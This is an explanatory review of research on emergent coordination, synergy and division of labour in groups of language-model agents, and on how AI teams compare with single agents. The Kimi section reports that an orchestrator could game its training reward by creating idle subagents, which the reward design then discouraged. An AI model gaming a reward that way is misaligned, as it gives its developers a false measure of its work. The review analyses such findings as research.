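Suppose the target is 55, as in an example from Riedl's (2026) summary of the work, and all ten agents use binary search, guessing the middle of the range that still seems possible. They guess 25, then 12, then 6, and the totals of 250, 120 and 60 are too high. They then try 3, 4 and 5, and the totals of 30, 40 and 50 are too low. Now 5 seems too low to each agent and 6 seems too high, so the total swings between 50 and 60. It can never reach 55, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. Five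 agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6 would solve the game, but the feedback gives no agent a reason to join one half rather than the other.

The game is useful because, for most targets, a group can win only if its members behave differently. Riedl doesn't use it to show that a team beats one agent; one agent choosing the total itself would find the target by binary search in at most nine rounds.

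### Redundancy and synergy

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, and the result of a fair coin toss contains one bit. A witness who always reports the toss correctly provides one bit about it, while one who reports at random provides none.

When an observer uses two agents' reports to predict an outcome, it matters how the information about that outcome is spread between them. In the table, agents A and B each report "high" or "low" with equal probability.

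| How the outcome comes about | Bits from A alone | Bits from B alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B always agree, and the outcome matches them | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundancy |
| A and B are independent, and the outcome matches A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| A and B are independent, and the outcome is "high" if they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergy |

In the bottom row, A's report is useless until the observer also has B's. Real groups mix all of these, and information decomposition is a method for separating them:

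information from both = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

Mutual information alone doesn't determine how large each part is, so researchers have to add a definition. Suppose the outcome is "high" only when both independent agents report "high". Each report alone then provides about 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and both together provide 0.81. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-report amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* applies a different definition to the same case, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

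### Comparing the group with its members

One of Riedl's tests needs no such definition. It comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, and it concerns a macro signal, meaning a single quantity that describes the whole group. Here that quantity is the group's error, V, which is the total of the guesses minus the target. If X₁ to X₁₀ are the ten agents' guesses, each measured from a tenth of the target, the score is

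I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

where I stands for mutual information. The score is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' separate predictions added together. The games are short, so Riedl sorted every value into just two classes, high and low.

In the group that swings between 50 and 60, the present error predicts the next one perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. But each of the ten agents' guesses also predicts it perfectly, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Rosas and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, in which switches flip at random, except that the number switched on stays even or stays odd. Whether the number is even now predicts whether it will be even next time, although no single switch predicts anything, so the score is 1.

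A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every member that has it. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) shows that this overcounting can hide emergence in large groups, and corrects for it by adding shared information back.

A positive score doesn't prove that the members interact, either. Suppose three agents each toss a coin once and report the same result in two successive rounds. The majority in the first round predicts the majority in the second perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Each agent's report alone gives only about 0.19 bits. Subtracting all three from 1 bit leaves a score of about 0.43, although no agent has reacted to another. Synergy describes how information is distributed across the group, so an investigator needs other evidence to show whether interaction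 produced that distribution.

Riedl also tested smaller sets of agents. A pair test measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting the pair's next guesses. A triple test measures how well three agents' current guesses predict the group's next error, and how much they improve on the prediction from the best pair among them.

### Breaking identity and timing

Short records can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared each game with shuffled versions of itself. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps each round's total but removes any pattern that depends on agents keeping their identities across rounds, such as one agent always guessing low. Another shuffle cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them at random. Each guess stays with the agent that made it, but most of the links between one round and the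 next are lost.

The timing shuffle alone can't show that agents adapt to one another, because ten agents that each follow the feedback mechanically also produce a regular sequence. Riedl therefore repeated the tests after removing steady trends from each agent's guesses, and also ran a check that subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only perform binary search.

### What personas and thinking about others changed

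The main experiment used 600 groups of ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In 200 groups, the agents received only the rules and advice on strategy. In another 200, each agent also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the last 200, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Every prompt included an instruction to start with binary search.

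The groups' success rates did not differ significantly, but their patterns of behaviour did. Personas gave agents more lasting differences, with some consistently guessing higher than others or changing their guesses at a different rate. Thinking about others increased these differences further and also aligned the agents, in that their guesses now predicted where the group was heading. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

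| | Rules only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro test, average score above chance | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy in the pair test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triples predict the group's next error | No (p = 0.974) | No (p = 0.846) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Gain from a triple over its best pair | Slight (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

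Telling agents to think about others made their groups more predictable, but significant pair synergy was less than half as common as with personas alone, and a third agent's guess added almost nothing to what the best pair already revealed. Riedl's explanation is that agents who receive only group feedback adjust to the total rather than to individual agents. The agents' alignment was therefore largely redundancy, and the table supports a narrower conclusion than Riedl's claim that thinking about others turns a collection of agents into an integrated group.

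Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the two together did (an interaction of 0.24, p = 0.014). Each increased the benefit of the other by about 27%, measured on the odds of success. Redundancy alone isn't enough, since the members of the swinging group agree completely and never win. Riedl measured both quantities over the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop patterns. The result is still a correlation, because synergy was not randomly assigned to groups. A separate analysis of whether thinking about others raised success through synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

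### A weak signal in many groups

In the macro test, only about 3.5% of the experiments had a p-value below 0.05, although about 5% would if there were no effect. Yet when Riedl pooled all 600 p-values by Fisher's method, the result was below 10⁻¹⁶. These findings are compatible because pooling can combine many slight tendencies into very strong evidence. If every experiment had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant alone, but the pooled p-value would still be below 10⁻¹⁶.

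The macro test therefore gives evidence of a small tendency across many groups, but it can seldom show that a particular group is synergistic. Pooling also magnifies mistakes, because any slight unfairness in the comparison with shuffled games would bias all 600 results in the same way.

Riedl responds to such doubts with a long series of checks. The average macro score stayed above zero when Riedl removed trends, subtracted the mechanical binary search or estimated information in other ways. When Riedl used just the first ten rounds, the macro test remained significant only for the groups prompted to think about other agents (p = 0.028).

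The pair test was less stable. When Riedl sorted guesses into three classes instead of two and removed steady trends, the test found synergy in the groups with only rules and the groups with personas, but not in those that thought about others (p = 0.991). When Riedl subtracted mechanical binary search instead, only the groups that thought about others passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this the better comparison because it removes what agents would do without any coordination. That is reasonable, but it means that which groups show synergy depends on the choice of baseline.

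Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models.

| Model | Success with rules only | Success with personas | Success with personas and thinking about others | Macro test, pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

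The pooled macro test found an effect in only two of the four models, although corrected average scores were more favourable for the three stronger models. Thinking about others did not clearly improve on personas alone in any of them. Groups of the smallest model often failed even when their members differed. In 86% of its groups with rules only, the agents differed significantly from one another, but just 11% of those groups found the target.

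All of this comes from one game, and from models released in 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Part of the result also came from the prompts. The instruction to think about others told agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", which is close to a request for complementary roles. No group received this instruction without personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking about others from the effect of combining it with personas. Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment is good evidence that instructions can change how a group coordinates, but much weaker evidence that roles arise without being requested.

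### Why prediction may not separate identical agents

If ten copies of a model all reason about what the others will do, they may reach the same conclusion and make the same move. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this the symmetry trap. They studied agents that choose targets at the same moment without exchanging messages. An agent gets some targets only if no other agent chooses them, while other targets require every agent to choose them.

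Labels such as "Leader" and "Follower" did not by themselves help agents split up. With randomness switched off, the labelled agents never completed the task. Asking agents to predict each other helped them split up, although only about 30% of their predictions were right. It also led them to choose different targets when they needed to choose the same one and several looked equally good. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out one division of labour from the shared situation and then take the part that matched its label. This raised success across their test from 71.1% with mutual prediction to 99.6%.

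This may explain why Riedl's personas mattered. Riedl found that no particular persona affected success or synergy, and proposes that personas serve as markers that let otherwise identical agents differ.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared four language models with human groups of 2 to 17 players and found that people have another solution to the guessing game, in which some players stop changing their guesses. When the feedback included the size of the error, 19% of players in large human groups kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer people to coordinate. No language model agent did this. The models also overreacted to errors. For every 10 by which the total was wrong, human groups changed it by about 8 on average and model groups by about 14.

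In groups of two or three, however, all the models beat people when the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", as in Riedl's experiment. But people improved over successive games, and the models mostly did not. Mixing different models increased variety among the agents but did not make the groups more successful. Advice to develop consistent roles had no systematic effect in small groups.

Maini and colleagues then trained a model to keep its guess more often. Groups often did best when their agents kept their guesses some of the time, rather than almost never or almost always. Riedl had made a similar change because Qwen3 agents tended to reason in endless loops about what the others were doing. Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once, which may have stabilised their groups as well as ending the loops.

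### A standard of proof for emergence

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They also rank evidence from weakest to strongest: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting when it will appear. They say that Riedl's random assignment of prompts identifies a cause and that the instruction to think about others provides control, but they offer only a conjecture for prediction.

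Riedl and Rosas's reporting rules would prevent several common mistakes. Researchers should state what they count as a part, which outcome they predict and over what interval, and then try at least one alternative. They should test their method on simple cases with known answers and repeat the analysis with another definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in recorded behaviour does not reveal the mechanism behind it, which is the problem with the three coin-tossing agents.

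Some critics think simpler measures would be enough. Riedl and Rosas reply that simpler measures often mix synergy with redundancy, and that researchers can use the distinction between the two even when they can't calculate every part. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) raises a more technical objection, proving that no standard decomposition can make the parts add up correctly for every subset of a group of three or more. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) also examines this inconsistency. The problem mostly doesn't affect Riedl's results, because the pair test involves only two agents and the macro and triple tests use ordinary mutual information. But it is an obstacle to a complete account of how information is distributed among ten agents, and a greater one for a thousand.

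The proposed criterion is also too weak to establish emergence, meaning organisation that nobody wrote into the instructions. Synergy can exist because the agents were prompted to produce it, or without any interaction between them. It is also different from having a goal, which would have to be established by something like the causal test of Jørgensen and colleagues. Cutting the links between the agents would test for interaction more directly.

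Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, did this with groups of four agents. They point out that Riedl's agents knew they belonged to a group and had instructions to help it. In their own experiment, no prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the four each held half of a calculation. For example, one might have a number whose digits add up to 34 and the other a number whose digits add up to 39, and both had to report the product of those sums, 1,326. Each agent also had a storage space that seemed to be its own but was shared.

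Two researchers built separate versions of the experiment, and the team fixed the design and analysis before comparing results. With shared storage, both agents reported the correct product in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private storage that looked exactly the same, they never did. This result is much easier to interpret than a small difference in bits, but it shows only that the agents used each other's results, not that they intended to communicate.

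The agents' behaviour still depended on their instructions, which advised every agent to "check your workspace again before submitting". When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed this advice, agents running GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, went from reading each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50 in both versions. They still looked at the storage space at the start, when it was empty, but not after their partner had written in it.

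## Simulated societies of language model agents without assigned roles

The agents that Abrahamsson and colleagues tested could help each other only if one saved a result and another looked for it. Across nine models, in 493 of the 501 runs where an entry was visible to other agents, one of them read it. But some models always saved their half of the calculation and others never did. In a simulated world, whatever agents build stays where others can see it, so they don't have to decide to leave notes.

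### SwarmWorld

Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) put hundreds of identical agents into a simulated world without assigning them roles. *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary of the work by the research institute Envisioning, describes the world as a space with materials and a fixed set of possible actions. The agents design devices and write the programs that control them. After the agents have gone, a simulator tests whether the devices work by exposing them to disturbances the agents never saw.

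Each agent observes only its own surroundings. Agents usually reused technology after coming across an existing device rather than hearing about one from another agent. They could then copy the device, improve it or rerun its control program. This is stigmergy, but a working device carries more information than an ant's scent trail because an agent can also learn from it how to build another.

The agents came to act as explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. They switched between these roles, and the switches correlated with how mature the society's technology was. This is better evidence of division of labour than of specialisation.

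Agents may become caretakers because enough others are already building, or because the world now contains devices that need care. In the second case, a lone agent would also become a caretaker. An experimenter could test this by putting one agent into a world full of devices that earlier agents had left. If it spent its time on repairs, the state of the world would be enough to explain the role.

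Pal and colleagues also compared their societies with the best results from many separate searches by isolated agents. The societies produced a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but isolated agents were still competitive at producing the single strongest device.

That pattern makes sense if the societies' advantage comes from building on earlier work. Suppose a device needs three parts, and an agent has a one-in-ten chance of working out each. Only about one isolated agent in a thousand would work out all three. In a shared world, one agent can find the first part and another can start from there. But if a device needs only one good idea, a thousand isolated agents may do just as well as a society.

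The comparison supports the claim that a group can do what its members can't do separately, at least for the range of technology. It provides less evidence about the roles, because agents could have gained just as much from copying devices if they had all explored, built and repaired in equal measure. Isolating the agents also doesn't remove the influence of the possible actions, which the experimenters supplied, or of the model's training data, which presumably included many descriptions of human settlements with explorers, builders and caretakers.

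In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera ran villages of agents in the game Minecraft, and agents with a common goal became farmers, miners and guards. The agents had social awareness modules, which made each one consider what the others were doing and thinking. When Altera removed these modules, the agents' roles were more alike and didn't last. This is evidence that the roles depended on attention to other agents, but Altera had built that attention into the design.

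### Choosing roles in turn

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, varied how much the agents had to organise themselves. The experiments used eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented business problems, from a simple security review to a conflict over resources between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief.

The table compares four procedures for groups of eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Another AI model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

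| Procedure | How agents get their roles | What they know by then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | They choose one after another, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | They all announce a role, then choose | The roles that others announced | 0.510 |
| Shared | They all choose at once | Who did what in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

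These results support only part of the advice in Dochkina's title. Agents that chose in turn did better than agents with a coordinator, but agents that all chose at once did about a fifth worse. Dochkina attributes this to duplicated roles. The two specialists who toss coins have the same problem when they pick the same task. Choosing in turn solves it because each agent has different information when it chooses.

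In groups of 16, taking turns also raised scores compared with using a coordinator, by about 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% for both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

But the sequential agents chose their own roles and also read what others had already finished, while the coordinated agents worked in parallel. The improvement may therefore come from the reading rather than the choice of roles. Assigning roles to the agents in the queue would separate the two effects, but Dochkina reports no such comparison. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers. Finished work is a very well-defined input, so this finding makes it more plausible that reading it helped the sequential agents.

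The agents chose many different roles and kept them only briefly. Groups of eight produced 5,006 different role names over the experiments, and groups of 64 produced 5,010. Some of this variety may be only in the wording, since "security reviewer" and "security analyst" would count as two roles. A group of 16 Claude agents used 115 names in ten tasks. Dochkina's index of role stability was close to zero, meaning that agents divided labour by taking up a new role for each task instead of specialising in one.

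Roles did last in a different set of experiments, where each agent had a skill profile that changed with experience and the system assigned subtasks based on those profiles. The stability index was 0.750 for groups of four and 0.906 for groups of 64. The mechanism resembles the threshold model in which ants become more sensitive to work they have done before, but here the designers wrote the rule that turned experience into a lasting role. Dochkina also reports the share of unique roles as 75% and 91% for the same group sizes, so it isn't clear that the stability figures are a separate measurement.

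Dochkina reports that hierarchies emerged but stayed shallow. Their depth rose from 1 in groups of four to 2 in groups of 64, which Dochkina describes as at most two layers of management. But depth was measured as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, so the figures are evidence of short chains of work and don't show that any agent was in charge. If one agent writes a budget and another uses it in a plan, the chain gets longer, but neither agent has assigned, approved or stopped the other's work.

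Whether autonomy helped also depended on the model. In a comparison with eight agents, letting them choose roles freely raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only above a threshold of capability. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and GLM-5 did gain from choosing roles in sequence, as did GPT-4.1-mini, which was not a strong model even then. The results fit the weaker conclusion that less capable models need more help from the procedure.

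Some agents chose not to contribute. In groups of 256 working on the simplest tasks, about 45% abstained, and the groups scored no better than groups of 64. The sequential procedure explicitly let agents abstain and had them choose a role, so all that emerged was which agents worked and what they called themselves. Still, abstaining looks like a sensible response to having too many workers.

Dochkina also removed agents from groups of 32, including well-connected ones, and quality recovered within one round. This recovery is weak evidence that the remaining agents noticed a gap and filled it, because any capable copy can do the next task.

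### A group memory that outlasts its records

Most human groups keep some of their habits when members leave. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) tests an extreme case, in which every member forgets everything after each turn.

Three agents could send messages and use a shared store of text. At the start of each cycle, an agent had only its tools and two short prompts. One was an instruction to be "curious and creative" and to "Explore and play!" The other gave the cycle number and the instruction "Continue your work", although the agent could not remember any earlier work.

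Text in the store decayed with age too. The chance that a letter or digit would be corrupted rose from about 3% at three cycles to 50% at ten, and the system deleted the text at about 16. Anything the group still knew after that must have survived because agents kept reading it and writing it down again.

Each of the ten main runs lasted 100 cycles, during which the agents wrote stories and reflections and invented places. Jones and Hauert looked for names and phrases that the group used at least ten times, over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. They found many, such as "Void Garden" and "Memory Palace", and some names lasted for almost a whole run. The group thus kept names and phrases in use for longer than any agent's memory or any single record lasted.

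The groups managed their stores in three ways. In four runs, they kept adding to a few large entries, so between 38% and 52% of the stored text they read was corrupt. In another four, they wrote fresh entries in each cycle and read them in the next, which kept the corruption between 5% and 18%. In the last two, they created hundreds of descriptive titles and used the list as a memory. Titles stay intact until the system deletes the entry.

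Five groups had two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent, and five had one Claude, one Kimi and one Gemini agent. All three ways of using the store appeared in both kinds of group, so the choice of models does not explain the differences in how groups used it. The agents also could not have remembered their group's habits. The most likely explanation is that they picked up the habits from the store itself, because an agent that finds a neat series of entries tends to add another in the same style.

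Jones and Hauert also write that their runs reliably produced role allocation. They track the flow of stored text, the vocabulary and recurring themes, but do not measure which agent did what. Lasting differences between agents would be hard to interpret anyway, because every group mixed at least two models. Claude agents checked their messages 90.4% of the time and Kimi agents 81.7%, but Gemini agents only 24.8%. A Gemini agent might therefore seem to have taken on a solitary role in its group just because it runs on Gemini.

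Agents have strong habits of this kind even when they are alone. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), seven agents that were given no task managed projects of their own, and six of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 or o3. One of the o3 agents decided to build a knowledge base, started reading about ant colonies, and then designed and debugged an algorithm with "negative pheromones". If it had done this in a group, an observer could easily have thought it had taken on the role of researcher.

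Behaviour in the decaying store depended heavily on the prompt. Jones and Hauert found that agents with the usual helpful persona tended to look around, find nothing to do and stop. Adding the words "curious" and "creative" was not enough to keep them active without an instruction to explore and play. When told to research, create and play, the groups tended to start with project management or imitation academic papers. The tool for listing the other agents also described them as "agents you can collaborate with", which comes close to inviting collaboration. Almost every group ended up naming its entries by cycle number, presumably because the prompt supplied one.

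Jones and Hauert did no runs without decay, so, as they acknowledge, it isn't known whether decay caused the groups to keep rewriting their material. A run with a single agent and the same store would be an equally useful control. The models refused or fell into repetition when Jones and Hauert asked them to write something of similar length within a single context. But a single agent that starts afresh each cycle and reads its own notes might be able to sustain "Void Garden".

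### Training one rule for every agent

Engineers can also train agents to organise themselves. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, trained a language model to follow one local rule, which every member of a group uses. No agent has a role, a permanent name or a view of the whole group.

In each round, an agent reads its task, its private evidence, short messages from its neighbours and its current commitment, such as an answer it has provisionally accepted. It then chooses an action, a message and any change to its commitment in one step. Each message records how new a claim is, how much support and conflict the claim has met, and how long the message has left before it expires. That time shortens whenever an agent passes the message on. An agent may reopen its commitment when conflicting evidence arrives.

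The model learned mainly by imitating a teacher's decisions. During training, Zou and colleagues shuffled the order and labels of the neighbours so that the model's decisions would not depend on either. They also had it predict how its own surroundings would change next, because a useful message has to suit what the other agents are about to do.

In one test, 64 agents each held a separate piece of the information needed for an answer. Groups using the learned rule succeeded 58.2% of the time, while groups that exchanged temporary messages or followed a fixed rule succeeded about 15% of the time. The same model also worked on the spatial tasks from *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), in which agents can signal only to those they are in contact with.

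Zou and colleagues prove that agents can never single out one of themselves if they share a deterministic rule and their situations are perfectly symmetrical. A leader can appear only if something distinguishes one agent from the rest, such as its evidence, its position, its history or a random draw. The same difficulty kept identical agents from solving Riedl's guessing game. An investigator who finds a leader among copies of one model should therefore look for what set it apart.

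The agents in a Waggle group were trained to coordinate, but nobody specified who should do what, so the group's particular organisation is emergent while its tendency to organise is not. A fixed program also checks that each message is legal and removes expired ones.

### Conventions and biases without roles

A population can have properties that its members lack even when all of them do the same work. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied this with a naming game. Two agents each pick a name from a list and gain points if their choices match, then play again with other partners. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds. Whole populations settled on one name without a leader or an announcement.

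Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. A small imbalance in how agents respond to failure could produce this. Suppose 1,000 agents start by choosing A or B with equal probability and keep their choice after a match. After a mismatch, agents that chose B switch 60% of the time, while those that chose A switch 40% of the time. About 500 agents choose A in the first round, 550 in the second and 600 in the third, and before long nearly all agents choose A.

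Asking each of these agents for a name just once would reveal no bias. The bias is in how they react to one another, so it appears only when they interact or when someone tests an agent with a history of failed rounds. Cutting the links between the agents would remove this sort of collective bias and leave the split at about half and half, so it passes a test that the thousand copies selling the same shares fail.

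Agents can share a convention without sharing a goal. Ashery and colleagues found that a committed minority of agents could impose a different convention on the rest of the population. A group trying to preserve its old convention would have had to resist the change, but these agents were only trying to match their next partner.

The outcome also depends on the number of agents. With the same switching rule, a group of two would settle on A only about 60% of the time, because chance decides many of the games before the imbalance has any effect, while a group of 1,000 would almost always do so. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn what the individuals preferred, and that these effects change with group size in unexpected, nonlinear ways. Tests of three or even thirty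 agents may therefore poorly predict what a thousand copies of the same model will do.

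## Comparisons of AI teams with single agents

In most commercial systems, a developer puts an orchestrator in charge, so the agents don't find their own roles. Such teams are of little use for studying emergence but useful for studying capability and goals, because a researcher can give the same task to a team and to a single agent. These comparisons matter because Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

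### Orchestrators

An orchestrator starts each of its helpers, called subagents, with a fresh context that contains only one part of the task, then combines their results. The developer set up this hierarchy by giving the orchestrator the power to create and instruct subagents, so it isn't emergent.

Training can still change how the orchestrator uses this power. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, explain how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to run what it calls an agent swarm. Only the orchestrator learned. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well, and training them all together would have rewarded some for others' work. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

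reward = λ₁ × (creating subagents) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

Without the first part, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. With only the first and third parts, it could collect reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the second part discouraged. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrank to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the result.

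The Kimi Team also limited the orchestrator's time, which they measured in "critical steps". Each stage counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. If it splits the longest job into two of 15 steps, the stage counts as 16, although the total work is still 53 steps. The training tasks included no instruction to work in parallel, but many were too long for one agent to finish within the limits.

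The maximum number of subagents has grown quickly. Kimi gave it as 100 for K2.5, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives 300 for the later K2.6, with up to 4,000 steps. It also describes the swarm as an organisation "designed by AI itself". The orchestrator does choose the number of subagents and their specialities for each task, but Moonshot decided that there would be an orchestrator and rewarded it in training for creating subagents. Only the orchestrator learned from the reward, so any goal that the swarm has is probably the orchestrator's.

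### What one agent can do with the same budget

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. A single agent that discarded its accumulated history whenever its context overflowed scored 74.9%, closing 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap. The swarm also beat the single agent by 6.3 points on a test of broad searches and by 16.7 points on an internal test, but the Kimi Team built the internal test to reward parallel work.

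The swarm's clearest advantage is speed. On the broad searches, it reached a given score three to more than four times as fast as a single agent. But counting critical steps leaves out most of the work that subagents do in parallel, so these results don't compare a team and a single agent with equal computation. A company may be willing to pay for the extra work to get results sooner, but a fair test of what a group can do has to give both the same computing budget.

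Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well. If agents work from the same material and pass each other messages about it, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. In terms of mutual information,

I(answer; full material) ≥ I(answer; messages)

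An agent that reads a whole server log can use lines that a colleague's summary would leave out. The argument that this favours a single agent assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so a good summary may help them more than the original. The argument also doesn't cover material that is too large for any one agent to read.

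Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. Each had the same budget of thinking tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes while reasoning. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for the closest team, a pair of debaters. Equal budgets were hard to enforce. When Gemini models received the same nominal budget, teams produced more visible reasoning than single agents because they made several separate calls.

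*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, also at matched budgets. It compares debate and mixture-of-agents with two ways of using one model, which are taking a vote among its repeated answers and having it revise its own work. In mixture-of-agents, several models answer a question and another combines their answers. This method was the most efficient. The largest gains, about 9 percentage points, came on harder tasks with 15 to 20 times the budget of a single line of reasoning. The two results may be compatible, since one long line of reasoning could work best with a small budget and combining several attempts could work best with a large one. But the members of a mixture-of-agents all answer the same question, so its advantage doesn't come from dividing labour.

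### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, and covers work that takes many steps and uses tools. It reports tests of 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, all with the same tools and instructions. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most teams were small. Some teams had an orchestrator, some debated as equals, and some did both. In the simplest teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. The table gives the average change in success relative to a single agent.

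| Task | Success of a single agent | Agents that never communicate | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all the tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis suits a team because its parts can be done separately. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. In the Minecraft task, each move changes which moves are possible next. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. Teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory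 and a third to craft, although looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

Even in finance, agents that never communicated achieved about 70% of the gain of orchestrated teams. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from exploring more of the problem, and the rest from coordination.

The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues report matching the total reasoning tokens, but also report about three times as many successes per token for single agents as for orchestrated teams. The two succeeded almost equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure. If so, the teams' losses are even worse than they look, and some of their gain in finance may have come from the extra tokens.

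Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They consider this their most robust result, and it would mean that teams lose their advantage on any fixed task as models improve. But chance could produce part of the pattern, because any team looks worse when compared with a single agent that scored well through luck. Two of the six tests used only 20 problems for each combination, which makes lucky scores more likely.

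Among Kim's mixed teams, those with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better at web research than those with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents, in all three model families. This suggests that the most capable model need not be the orchestrator, whereas in Garicano's theory of the firm the most knowledgeable people belong at the top, where they handle the exceptions. An orchestrator that splits up every job at the start needs different skills from a manager who receives only the problems that others couldn't solve.

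### How errors spread

An orchestrator can also catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. Kim and colleagues used the agents' records to estimate how much coordination failures multiplied errors, with a single agent set at 1. The figure was 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, 7.8 for teams of equals and 17.2 for agents that never communicated.

Isolated agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for single agents, which is about 1.2 times as often. The error figures above therefore don't mean that isolated agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Those figures also did not clearly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams.

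Agents under an orchestrator left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for isolated agents. But coordination introduced mistakes of its own, such as two agents misreading each other's messages. The rate of these mistakes was 1.8% in teams with only an orchestrator and 12.4% in teams whose subagents also talked to each other directly.

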